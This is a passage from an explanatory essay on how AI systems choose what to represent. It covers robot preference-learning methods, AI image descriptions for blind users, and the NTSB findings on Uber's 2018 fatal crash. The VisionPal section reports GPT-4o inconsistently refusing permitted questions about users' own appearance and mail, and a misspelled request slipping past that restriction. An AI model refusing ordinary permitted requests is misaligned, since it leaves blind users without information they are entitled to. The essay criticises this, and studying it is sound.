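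Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, use people's behaviour to find what the instruction left out. Their method, PLGA, would work like this in Ruth's house:

1. Ruth demonstrates two trips under the same instruction. She goes around the table when the laptop is out and takes the direct route when it isn't. LGA keeps only the cup and the destination, so it gives both scenes the same description. Her routes differ by more than a set threshold, so something outside the description must have changed her behaviour.
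2. The program tells GPT-4 which objects the two scenes share, which ones differ, and that the user took a different route. GPT-4 returns possible preferences with confidence scores that add up to 1, perhaps "avoid electronics" at 0.8, "avoid clutter" at 0.15 and "avoid shiny things" at 0.05.
3. The program measures how spread out these scores are by their entropy, −Σ p log p, which is about 0.6 here. Peng and colleagues set the threshold at 1.0, so the robot adopts "avoid electronics". If GPT-4 had offered five preferences at 0.2 each, the entropy would have been 1.6 and the robot would have asked Ruth for her reason.
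4. GPT-4 goes through the possible objects again, this time with "avoid electronics" added to the instruction, and keeps the laptop.
5. The robot learns its policy from images that show only the objects GPT-4 kept.

The prompt to GPT-4 includes the fact that Ruth's route changed, but not how it changed. Someone who carried the cup straight to the laptop because she drinks coffee while she works would produce the same prompt. Peng and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest describing the routes to the language model in future versions.

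The entropy test also detects only whether GPT-4 is unsure, so it misses cases where GPT-4 is confident but wrong. Suppose the laptop was lying next to a stack of Ruth's watercolours, and she put both away before the second trip but was worried only about the watercolours. GPT-4 might still give "avoid electronics" a score of 0.9. The entropy would be about 0.3, so the robot wouldn't ask. On a day when only the watercolours were out, it would carry the coffee over them.

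Peng and colleagues first tested PLGA on a simulated robot arm in nine scenarios. In one, for example, the arm had to pick only ripe tomatoes, and in another it had to sweep food around a stove only when the stove was hot. Each scenario had 20 demonstrations, and the important feature was present in half. PLGA tended to do better than LGA and than a robot that learned from the full images, but the gain was statistically significant in only four of the nine scenarios. The researchers had chosen preferences that most people share, so the experiment mainly tested GPT-4's common sense.

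A second experiment came closer to Ruth's situation. Twelve participants each named a favourite food, a preferred dish to put food on and a type of object to avoid. GPT-4's guesses varied more for these personal preferences than for the general ones, so the entropy test could identify cases where the robot should ask. Robots that received the participants' answers succeeded significantly more often than robots that used only the instruction. Participants also found it less frustrating to state a preference in words than to edit a list of features, which Peng and colleagues say is not surprising. Success was measured against the list of features that each participant had written out, so this is the only study of the five methods in which users decided what counted as right.

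The team also ran PLGA on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. After demonstrations in which it walked around a drill, Spot avoided a laptop, which had not appeared in its training, and walked across a pair of trousers. When it failed, it was usually because the captioning software couldn't describe an object well after detecting it. A bad description could also make the system leave out Ruth's laptop before her preferences had any effect.

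### Adding features and ignoring others

PLGA selects only which objects stay in the picture, and it does so once. It can't represent how far from the laptop the cup should be, and it can't keep learning as the user reacts. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems with a method called ALGAE, which alternates between adding a feature and fitting the weights.

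In the coffee scene, the robot would start with a single feature, its distance to the goal. It fits a weight and works out its best route, which goes straight over the laptop. GPT-4o then receives this route and Ruth's, names one feature that explains the difference, such as the distance from the cup to the laptop, and writes code to calculate it. The robot adds the feature, refits the weights and compares its new route with Ruth's. If they still differ, the process repeats.

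Peng and colleagues tried this on almost the same scene, with a simulated arm carrying a coffee cup past a laptop. They scored routes from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. When the laptop moved to a new place after training, ALGAE scored 0.93. A language model that proposed all the features at once scored 0.54, and one that also proposed the weights, without seeing any demonstration, scored 0.61. ALGAE did less well at keeping the cup away from a person, scoring 0.53 when the person moved, no better than the language model that proposed both features and weights.

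In these experiments, the robot decided whether to stop by comparing the two routes on the true features, which the researchers had built into the simulated user's preferences. A robot in Ruth's kitchen would have no such list. Peng and colleagues say that ideally a person would judge whether the robot is behaving as desired. They also say that ALGAE is effective only if the language model's expectations agree with the desired behaviour. One reason for this limit is that GPT-4o is prompted to choose the most likely object when several could explain the difference. Each round has to produce a new feature, so Ruth's watercolours might still come up later, but by then the robot would have collected several wrong guesses.

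Wrong guesses do harm when the robot builds them into its reward function, as it might with the window. Masked IRL, the 2025 method of Hwang and colleagues, reduces this risk. The robot's state is a list of 19 numbers that give the position and rotation of its gripper and the positions of a table, a laptop and a person. Told to stay away from the laptop, GPT-4o marks the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant and the rest as irrelevant. During training, the program adds random noise to each irrelevant number in turn and penalises the reward function if its output changes:

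total loss = L_IRL + λ · L_mask.

L_IRL measures how badly the reward function explains the demonstrations, and L_mask adds up the changes in predicted reward caused by irrelevant numbers. For example, if the person's position is irrelevant but the predicted reward drops when the person moves a little, L_mask rises.

For comparison, Hwang and colleagues also tried deleting the irrelevant numbers entirely. This worked when the marks were correct but did poorly when GPT-4o supplied them, probably because the robot cannot recover a deleted number. A penalty lets demonstrations outweigh a mistaken mark, so if GPT-4o wrongly marks the laptop as irrelevant, Ruth can still teach the robot to avoid it by demonstrating this often enough. A robot that received the instruction but no marks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well as Masked IRL.

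Given clear instructions, GPT-4o kept every relevant number, but about a fifth of the numbers it kept were irrelevant. For vague instructions such as "stay away", GPT-5 first guessed what the user meant by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path. Its guesses included the correct reading 76% of the time, and the resulting marks missed about 12% of the relevant numbers.

The simulated users in this study had 242 different preferences, built from five features: the distances to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the angle of the mug. A user could seek, avoid or ignore each feature, which makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations, less the one in which the user ignores everything. The experiment therefore tested whether a robot can learn unusual weights for these five features, such as those of a user who wants the mug close to the laptop. It included no users who cared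 about anything else, such as the rug.

### Correcting the robot in words

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a method in which the user's words determine the features and demonstrations determine their weights. When Ruth says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", GPT-4o can make three kinds of edit, always in the same order.

In the first step, ADD, GPT-4o decides whether the existing features already cover the correction, and if they don't, it names a new one and writes the code for it. GENERALIZE then infers the intention behind the correction and widens features to match, so "distance to the laptop" may become "distance to electronics". Finally, MASK goes through the features one at a time and removes those the task doesn't need.

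The developers use a sequence of five scenes to show how the edits build up. The user wants to keep coffee away from all electronic devices but never says so in general terms.

| Scene | What the user says | Change to the features |
|---|---|---|
| A bowl | go near the bowl (a mistake) | ADD distance to the bowl |
| A bowl and a laptop | don't spill on the laptop | ADD distance to the laptop |
| The bowl overlapping the laptop | ignore the bowl | MASK distance to the bowl |
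| A phone overlapping the laptop | good, don't spill on the laptop | none |
| The phone alone | don't spill on the phone either | GENERALIZE from the laptop to electronics |

The scene with the phone and laptop together is the most worrying. The robot satisfies the user by keeping the coffee away from the phone, but it does so only because the phone is next to the laptop. It has no feature for the phone itself, and the user finds this out only when the laptop is gone and the robot heads for the phone. A user who judges the robot by its behaviour can therefore approve a list of features that later fails.

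In tests on a simulated kitchen grid and a similar grid with lava, each method started from a faulty list of features and received a correction such as "Don't burn yourself on the stove." Fixing the list could require adding, widening or removing features, or a combination of these. When it required all three, FLEX scored 0.99 on the scale from worst to best route. A method that started with every feature it could generate and only removed some scored 0.83, a single prompt asking GPT-4o to rewrite the list scored 0.78, and ALGAE scored 0.69. When the list only needed an addition, ALGAE and FLEX both scored 1.00, so FLEX's advantage comes from being able to widen and remove features.

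The individual edits are less reliable than one would expect from the score of 0.99. In 105 separate trials of each, ADD gave the wrong result 8.6% of the time, GENERALIZE 5.7% and MASK 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one error. Some wrong edits presumably don't affect the route, and the user can correct others later.

Twelve people then used FLEX, ALGAE and the removal-only method, each on a different task with a simulated arm that carried coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball. They typed five corrections per task, then rated the robot. Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for performing the task, understanding what they meant and leaving other things unchanged. Between FLEX and the removal-only method, only the difference in understanding was significant. Separately, the developers used the participants' corrections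 and expert demonstrations to train reward functions for a real arm, and FLEX learned the intended preference by the end of the sequence.

### Users with unusual preferences

In each task of the FLEX study, participants taught the robot a preference that the experimenters had set, such as avoiding electronics while carrying coffee, rather than one of their own. The experimenters showed them the ideal route next to the robot's current one. This made the results comparable, and it's a reasonable way to test whether GPT-4o can interpret ordinary people's wording. But the preferences would be easy for GPT-4o to guess, and participants didn't have to work out what they wanted.

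*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that FLEX handles widely held preferences easily but breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones. Its default is the language model's idea of what usually matters. In a footnote to the PLGA paper, Peng and colleagues note that internet text, from which language models learn most of what they know, does not represent the preferences of people worldwide.

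GENERALIZE shows how the default can work against someone. Suppose Ruth cares about her laptop but not about the old radio next to it. She says "don't spill on my laptop", and FLEX widens the feature to electronics. The robot now makes detours around the radio as well, because its features no longer distinguish the radio from the laptop. FLEX has no edit that narrows a feature, so if Ruth complains, GPT-4o would have to add a laptop feature again without widening it, and mask the electronics feature. If it only masked the electronics feature, the laptop would lose its protection too.

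The opposite problem arises if Ruth wants the robot to be careful with anything that belongs to her. FLEX widens features using properties that someone has listed for each object. In the coffee scene, the laptop's properties are "laptop", "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic". Ownership isn't on the list, and the prompt restricts GPT-4o to listed properties, so Ruth would have to name her possessions one by one.

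In both cases Ruth does extra work that a more typical user avoids, but nobody has measured how much. A study could let participants bring their own preferences, including strange ones, and count the corrections each person makes before the robot behaves as they want. In the experiment where PLGA's users stated their own preferences, the robots did better when they had the users' answers, which gives some reason for optimism. But the researchers asked every participant, whereas a robot that is confident in a wrong guess would never ask.

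Features can also come from users directly. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) worked with a small wheeled robot that finds lost items. One user might want it to bark and sniff about like a dog, and another might prefer a methodical search and a simple chime. Twenty-five people designed the robot's signals by browsing thousands of videos, sounds and head movements. The researchers assumed that the options a person chose to try had something in common that the ignored ones lacked, and trained a neural network to find features that separated the two groups. They point out that signals suit this kind of research because participants don't have to be told what to prefer.

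With a different group of 42 people, these features captured preferences better than features learned from the signals alone. The features came from the pooled choices of the first 25 people, not from a language model's predictions about what people usually care about. Someone who cared about a quality that none of those 25 had noticed would still face the same difficulty as Ruth with her watercolours.

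### Two people and one robot

All five methods, from LGA to FLEX, treat the demonstrations or corrections for a given task as coming from one person with one set of preferences. This assumption fails if Ruth and Omar share the robot. Suppose the robot has features for length and for passing over the laptop, with the weight for length fixed at −1. With the laptop out, Ruth demonstrates the detour ten times and Omar demonstrates the direct route ten times. The weight that best explains all twenty trips makes both routes equally likely. Since the detour scores −6, the direct route must also score −6, so the laptop gets a weight of −2. The robot then has no reason to prefer either route, even though Ruth and Omar were each consistent in their choice.

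PLGA would have a different problem. If it compared one of Ruth's trips with one of Omar's, it would find two different routes through the same scene, and GPT-4 would have to explain the change from an empty list of differences between the scenes. In FLEX, GPT-4o receives the earlier corrections as a single list that doesn't record who gave them. If Ruth tells the robot to avoid the laptop and Omar then tells it to stop wandering and take the short way, GPT-4o could reasonably treat this as a change of mind and remove the laptop feature, just as it removed the bowl.

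The robot could keep a separate set of weights for each user and apply the set that belongs to whoever gave the order. This works for the robot that finds lost items, because a bark or a chime mainly concerns the person who asked. A robot fetching coffee also has to count the features that matter to other people. If it uses only Omar's weights when he orders a cup, it passes over Ruth's laptop, which is 8 points worse for her and 2 points better for him. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) approaches such conflicts with gradual argumentation, a formal method in which arguments for and against an option strengthen or weaken one another. This kind of method can weigh Ruth's objection only if the robot still has a feature that represents it.

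The language model's default helps a visitor who leaves her phone on the table, because she has never demonstrated anything to the robot or corrected it. If Ruth's complaint about the laptop has led the robot to avoid all electronics, it will avoid the visitor's phone too. The same edit makes the robot walk around an old radio, but it is the only thing protecting the phone.

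## AI image descriptions for blind people

Ruth can see her laptop, so she can tell when the robot fails to take it into account, but a blind person who asks a program to describe a photograph usually can't check the description against the picture. The description is itself the abstraction, and whoever decides what goes into it decides which parts of the picture the user will know about.

For years most descriptions came as alt text, which a web page's author attaches to an image and a screen reader reads aloud. Much of it was missing or useless, and software that generated descriptions instead often produced little more than a list of objects. For *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?*, Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020) interviewed 28 blind and low-vision people about images from seven kinds of source, including news sites, online shops and employers' websites. The title comes from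 a woman's complaint that Facebook sometimes gave her only the words "person, shoes, and trees". Every item may well have been in the picture, but she wondered whether the words meant someone wearing nothing but shoes and standing on top of a tree.

### One picture, five purposes

The people Stangl and her colleagues interviewed wanted different details depending on where they found an image. On a shopping site they asked about the colour of a shirt, the length of its sleeves and how it fitted the model. On an employer's website they cared more about faces, because they didn't want to join a staff who all looked miserable. One man also wanted to know whether the board members were "a bunch of white guys".

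A shop and an employer use different pictures, so these interviews can't separate the effect of the purpose from the effect of the picture. Stangl, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Going Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Image Descriptions*, separated them by placing the same images in different scenarios. A scenario combines the source of an image with what the person wants to find out. Twenty-eight blind and low-vision people considered five images in five scenarios each, which produced 700 responses. Stangl and colleagues found that the details people wanted followed the purpose:

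| Purpose | What participants mainly wanted to know |
|---|---|
| Learning about working conditions from a news site | what the people are doing and what the workplace is like |
| Buying a gift from an online shop | details of the goods |
| Finding out what a friend is up to on social media | why the friend posted the picture and how the people are related |
| Planning a trip on a travel site | where the place is and what the landscape looks like |
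| Sharing a photo of one's own | which place it shows and what the people are doing |

*Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (2024) reports that, for a photograph of a bazaar, participants wanted to know about the bazaar itself when they imagined reading the news, and about the shirts on sale when they imagined shopping. Suppose a program describes the photograph as "a crowded bazaar with stalls selling shirts". This leaves out whether the shirts have long or short sleeves, which doesn't matter to a news reader but does to someone choosing a gift. The same person may find the description sufficient one day and insufficient another, depending on what they are doing.

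Some preferences hardly changed with the scenario. According to *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022), participants consistently wanted to know who was in a picture, their facial expressions and the type of place, while interest in hair colour depended on the scenario. The consistently wanted details could form a minimum description. A description that included everything any of the five purposes calls for would serve all of them, but it would be tiresome to use because a listener has to wait through irrelevant details, such as shirts, that a sighted person can glance past.

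A program can partly guess what a person wants to know about an image from the website it appears on. In *Context-VQA* (2023), for example, people asked about twice as many "Where?" questions when an image appeared in a travel context. But a photo someone takes in her own kitchen isn't on a website, and she may want to know what is in a tin, whether the sausages are done or where she left her phone.

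### Asking for the rest

Multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, can instead give a short description and let the user ask for whatever else she needs. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week study of this approach with 20 blind and low-vision people. The researchers built an app called VisionPal, which ran on GPT-4o and worked much like Microsoft's description app Seeing AI. Participants took a photo, heard a description, asked questions if they had any and then filled in a short survey. The study took place in late 2024, so newer models would probably make fewer mistakes.

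The researchers instructed GPT-4o to describe each photo in one sentence, leave out anything obvious to a blind person and include what would very likely be useful to one. GPT-4o therefore had to guess what was useful without knowing why the person had taken the photo. The researchers kept the descriptions short partly to encourage questions, and participants asked questions in 375 of the 551 diary entries. Most often they asked the program to read text, such as the grams of sugar in a serving. They also asked it to identify objects, confirm something they suspected or describe a feature like the colour of a shirt.

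Of the first descriptions, 92% contained nothing false. The answers to follow-up questions were much less accurate. Of the 549 questions that the photo contained enough information to answer, GPT-4o answered 311 correctly and 35 truthfully but incompletely. Another 122 answers, or 22%, contained something false. It declined to answer 59 questions and gave an irrelevant answer or none to the remaining 22. When the question was about text, 35% of the answers contained something false, including wrong cooking times and medicine doses.

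Participants were nevertheless fairly happy with the descriptions, rating their satisfaction at 4.13 and their trust at 3.76 on average on five-point scales. Satisfaction had averaged 2.76 in the same group's earlier diary study, *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (2024), which had 16 participants and used an older captioning model. The two studies defined accuracy differently, so the even steeper rise that appears in their accuracy results is not a like-for-like comparison. The earlier study gave full marks to descriptions that matched how a human would describe the scene, as 32% did, while the newer one gave full marks to any description with nothing false in it.

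By that standard, a description can get full marks while omitting the one thing the user needed. The 92% figure therefore shows that the descriptions were true, but gives little indication of whether they were sufficient. Satisfaction ratings have a similar weakness, because low ratings tended to come from people who had found out about an error. One man asked whether his cheese had any blue mould on it, and the app answered that none was visible. A friend nearby could see the mould. If the man had been alone, he might have rated the answer highly and eaten the cheese.

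Participants also differed in how much they wanted to ask. VisionPal gave one-sentence descriptions by default to both a man who makes clay sculptures and a Paralympic athlete. The man started conversations about 46 of his 49 photos. He wanted to know how large a mug's handle looked next to its body and whether a piece seemed "functional" or "realistic" to a sighted person. The athlete asked about only 6 of her 26 photos. She wrote that getting all the information was "like pulling teeth" and preferred apps that needed less prompting.

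Users might do better if they could set the default themselves. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) taught 11 blind people several ways to steer Be My AI, the photo-description feature of the app Be My Eyes. Participants could ask for more or less detail, state a goal such as gaining muscle before asking about a food, or say that they only wanted to find the soup. They could also describe an object they were looking for, such as a green, round keychain with raised letters. They then used the app in their daily lives for ten days.

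Many participants adopted these techniques and invented others, and most of the 418 interactions in the study succeeded. But a typical conversation took three turns and the longest took 21, and the app's responses were more than ten times as long as what participants had typed or said. Be My AI also didn't save their preferences, so someone who wanted to hear only about the soup had to explain this again the next time. A robot that learns from Ruth's corrections, by contrast, can carry them over to the next trip.

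Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues found another problem that instructions about detail can't solve. Be My AI gave little or no help with aiming the camera, and it described positions relative to the edges of a photo that the user couldn't see. If the photo cuts off the expiry date on a carton, Be My AI can't report the date even when asked, and the user has no way of noticing that it is out of frame.

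### What nobody thinks to ask about

Even with a perfect photo and a model that never makes mistakes, a user can recover a missing detail only if they have some reason to ask about it. That reason can come from something they already know. One participant in the VisionPal study had put some old furniture outside to donate. To find out whether someone had collected it, he asked whether the photo showed a patch of dirt next to the sidewalk. The description had left this detail out, but he could ask about it because he knew where the furniture had been.

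Blind people may not know to ask about details they don't expect. In the 2020 interviews by Stangl and colleagues, a man brought up a picture of a computer adapter and asked the interviewer to describe it. He hadn't known until then that the adapter had a picture of a lightning bolt on it, and he said he definitely wanted that detail. Other participants hadn't known that a web page contained an image at all, so they couldn't ask about it.

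When an AI's description of an image leaves out a detail, a blind user may not know to ask about it. Suppose one photo shows a glass of lemonade on a garden table, and another shows the same glass with a wasp on the rim. If the program describes both as "a glass of lemonade on a table", the user can't tell the photos apart, so she can't choose to ask about wasps only when there is one.

She could ask about a list of worries for every photo. If she had ten worries, each justified in one photo out of a hundred, she would have to ask 1,000 questions per hundred photos to find about ten problems. VisionPal's users asked 626 questions about 551 photos, or slightly more than one per photo. A broad question like "is there anything unusual here?" takes less effort, but the program then decides what counts as unusual, so she again depends on its abstraction. A provider could also predict questions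 from what earlier users asked about similar photos. This would help the many people who want to know about sugar, but it would do little for someone with a rare allergy.

Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, report on a 2025 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind that included 290 blind and low-vision users of AI descriptions. About half used them every day, and 93% used them to read text. Among these users, 21% said that a mistake by the AI had hurt them, compared with about 9% of sighted users. One person asked for the directions on a tube of skin medication and was told to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". That was obviously wrong, but someone who hears 100 mg instead of 200 mg has no such clue. People can report only the mistakes they have discovered, so the true share is probably higher than 21%. Omissions are even harder to discover, and a survey question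 about mistakes would miss most of them.

### Describing the people in a picture

Providers deliberately leave out some details, especially about people, that blind readers sometimes want. *Alt text that informs*, a Microsoft article about the 2020 interviews, says that readers might want to know about the setting when a photo of a person appears in a news story, but more about the person's appearance when it appears on a dating site. Race, gender and disability are the hardest details to decide about, because the person in the picture also has an interest in the choice.

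Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021), in *It's Complicated*, interviewed 25 screen-reader users who were also people of colour, non-binary or transgender. Participants could therefore speak from experience about both relying on descriptions and often being described wrongly. They wanted to know what other people looked like much more often than they described their own appearance.

Participants who wanted this information pointed out that sighted people get it at a glance and act on it. One woman, Kai, posted a photo to introduce herself to a large training group, and someone who saw it invited her to a group for Black, Indigenous and other people of colour. This saved her some work, but she was disappointed that she had to depend on others to reach out and couldn't find them from their photos herself. Another participant, Blue, got into an online argument with an activist who told him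 he was talking to her as a typical man talks to a woman. He hadn't known she was a woman. Eleven participants thought this kind of information should be available to anyone who wants it, though nearly all of them felt embarrassed to ask a person for it.

Leaving out race and gender also doesn't stop blind people from forming an impression. Participants said they guessed people's race and gender from voices and turns of phrase, often by relying on stereotypes. Sophie, who is Indian, said other blind people regularly assumed she was white. A description that omits race may therefore leave a false assumption in place.

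The same interviews show why someone might not want a program to label them. Nineteen participants knew that others had misrepresented their race or gender, and 13 said it had affected them badly. These included 9 of the 11 non-binary and transgender participants and 4 of the 17 people of colour. At the time, Seeing AI sometimes estimated people's age and gender. Creo, who is neither a man nor a woman, tried it on several photos, and it labelled Creo a 35-year-old woman in one and a 50-year-old man in another.

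Better image recognition wouldn't fully solve the problems with describing people in photos. A program with only two gender labels mislabels every non-binary person. As one participant pointed out, two people who look the same can differ in gender, race and disability. The person in the photo may also not have agreed to let a program analyse it. Even a correct label can mislead by giving a feature too much weight. A sighted viewer may barely notice someone's skin colour, but a listener hears it as one of the few facts the describer chose to mention.

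When the describer doesn't know how a person identifies, 24 of the 25 participants preferred a compromise in which the describer mentions what is visible, such as "a person with darker skin", and leaves out the identity. If the describer knows the person's own words for themselves, those are better. The compromise has drawbacks, though. Hoang asked what "medium skin tone" means to someone who doesn't perceive colour. Two participants also thought that a sighted describer who has made an assumption about someone's identity should share it, because keeping quiet withholds information from the blind reader.

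A provider has to set a policy for millions of pictures without knowing who is in them, whether they consented or why the user is asking. Many users can't check what the program tells them, so a biased label could shape how they think about a whole group of people. Leaving a label out is also safer for the provider, even when it is worse for the user, because a wrong label can lead to a complaint, bad publicity or a lawsuit, while a user who never learns that something is missing is unlikely to complain.

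Bennett and colleagues note that by 2021 some companies had removed gender labels from their image-analysis products or withdrawn face-recognition software. Among the people they interviewed, six wanted AI descriptions of race, gender and disability despite the risk of bias, nine thought companies should withhold them for now, and ten doubted that they were appropriate at all.

The refusals in the VisionPal study show that such caution can work badly. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues had added no restrictions of their own, so the refusals came from GPT-4o. It repeatedly refused to answer one participant's questions about gender or eye colour, but described two others' own appearance when they asked. Another participant accidentally got past the restriction by misspelling his request as "Discord a man there". GPT-4o declined to read the details on one man's mail but read out another man's letter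 in full, including information about his salary.

This pattern is hard to defend from anyone's point of view. A rule that a typing error can defeat gives little protection to the person in the photo, and the user can't predict when she will get an answer. When she asks about her own eyes or mail, there may be no one else to protect. Hanuschock and Silverman recommend that developers not censor descriptions without the user's consent. This seems right for a user's own face and letters, but it's too simple for photos of other people, because the user can't consent for them.

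Almost all of Bennett and colleagues' participants wanted people to be able to control how an AI describes them and to refuse to be analyzed at all. A social network could give people some of this control by taking their pronouns from their profiles, but an app that describes a stranger at a bus stop has no profile to consult.

In that case, the provider could at least tell the user that something has been left out. The five-word description "One person, appearance not described" labels nobody and gives her a reason to ask. If the program then refuses, she knows she is missing something and can ask a friend. One VisionPal user, a 19-year-old woman, had noticed that the app wouldn't tell her about emotion, gender or eye colour. She would have preferred its best guess, with a warning that it might be wrong.

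## The self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe

Unlike VisionPal's users, Elaine Herzberg had not chosen to rely on an AI's description of the world. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, she was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, when a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h) and killed her. The car's sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, from about 350 feet (107 m) away. Its software then labelled her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian.

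The fullest account of the crash is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The board is an independent US agency that looks for the causes of accidents and does not assign blame. Uber gave the board's investigators the data the car had recorded, so they could list each label the software gave the object and where it expected the object to go.

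### From first detection to impact

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the left lane and stationary | none |
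| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | none |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | can no longer steer around it; holds back braking |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

"Other" meant an unknown object. The first label came from radar and the rest from lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The car was doing almost 45 mph for most of this time, then began to slow, but only for a right turn at the next junction. Uber employed an operator to sit at the wheel and take over in an emergency. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

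### How the labels produced the wrong paths

The software had four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and other. Most came with a goal, an assumption about where the object was heading. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally have the goal of travelling along it. An "other" object had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Pedestrians had a goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, the software could still predict from a person's movement that she would cross, but only while it kept labelling her a pedestrian.

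To predict a path, the software combined the goal with the object's tracking history, the list of places where it had been. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded this history and treated the object as new. Herzberg was about 10 feet from the median when the radar first detected her. The car hit her in the right-hand lane, which began about 33 feet from the median by the NTSB's measurements. She had therefore walked at least 23 feet in 5.6 seconds, or about 4 feet a second, so two positions a second apart would have shown that she was crossing.

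Keeping the history might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had stayed the same just long enough for the software to use some history, and it still predicted that she would travel up the left lane. The goals for vehicles and bicycles pointed along the road, while she was walking across it. The software ended up describing a woman pushing a bicycle across a lane the same way as a cyclist riding along it, although a driver should brake for the woman and can safely pass the cyclist.

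The NTSB gives two explanations for why the software never labelled her a pedestrian. In one passage, it attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk. In its later analysis, it says that the software could identify pedestrians, and that identifying objects is hard for any such system. The second explanation seems more likely, because the software could predict the paths of pedestrians away from crosswalks, which would have been pointless if it could never label anyone there a pedestrian.

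At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software registered an emergency. Avoiding a collision would have taken harder braking than Uber's limit of 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g). In such cases, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to act, without alerting her. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake up to the limit only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

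The delay probably mattered less than the late recognition. The car was about 22 m from Herzberg when the emergency began. Uber also capped the rate of increase in braking at 5 m/s³, so reaching full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds. A rough calculation that ignores equipment delays suggests that braking immediately within these limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph, or to about 23 mph under the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted later. But 3.9 seconds before impact, when the software predicted that she would travel up the left lane, the car was still 243 feet (74 m) away. Steady braking at 2.7 m/s², well under half the maximum braking Uber allowed, would have stopped the car before it reached her.

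### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. Her last glance down began 6 seconds before the impact and lasted 5 seconds. Four days after the crash, a police officer drove slowly towards a colleague who stood by the median in dark clothes like Herzberg's, and could see her from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact.

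The National Transportation Safety Board listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors. The company had no dedicated safety manager, rarely checked videos of its operators, and in autumn 2017 had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Uber also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, Volvo's braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and hit the pedestrian at under 10 mph in the other three. The board also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

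The NTSB treated the object categories as a risk that Uber should have managed. The agency expects software under development to make mistakes, and found that Uber hadn't adequately prepared for this one. Because of the categories, the software did nothing for more than four seconds, and neither the inattentive operator nor the disabled Volvo system stopped the car. An attentive operator might well have saved Herzberg's life even with the same categories.

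Better software might also have prevented the crash. When Uber simulated it with a version from September 2018, the software labelled her a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time. This version kept an object's history when its label changed and could predict that a pedestrian might cross anywhere. But the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the software had other changes too, so the simulation doesn't show how much these two changes contributed.

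Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects to naming the operator as the probable cause of the crash. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and he considers a loss of vigilance inevitable after so many uneventful trips. Uber also had reason to expect the problem, since it had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year. Green's view seems more useful for preventing the next crash, because a company can change its software and supervision more reliably than it can change people's attention.

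### Who is expected on a road

A rule that gives pedestrians a goal only near crosswalks implies a view about where people belong. Its predictions are often right, but Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing elsewhere. Uber trained its operators to watch for those pedestrians, yet its software assigned those pedestrians no goal. Arizona law requires pedestrians outside crosswalks to yield to vehicles, and it also requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any road. The software's goals reflected only the pedestrian's duty.

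The median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, but signs there directed people to the crosswalk 380 feet away. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks.

As with Ruth's laptop, an average can hide who is harmed. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Suppose someone crossed in front of the car on one trip in a thousand. If the software always predicted that no one would cross, it would be right on 99.9% of trips, and its mistakes would endanger only the people who crossed on the other 50.

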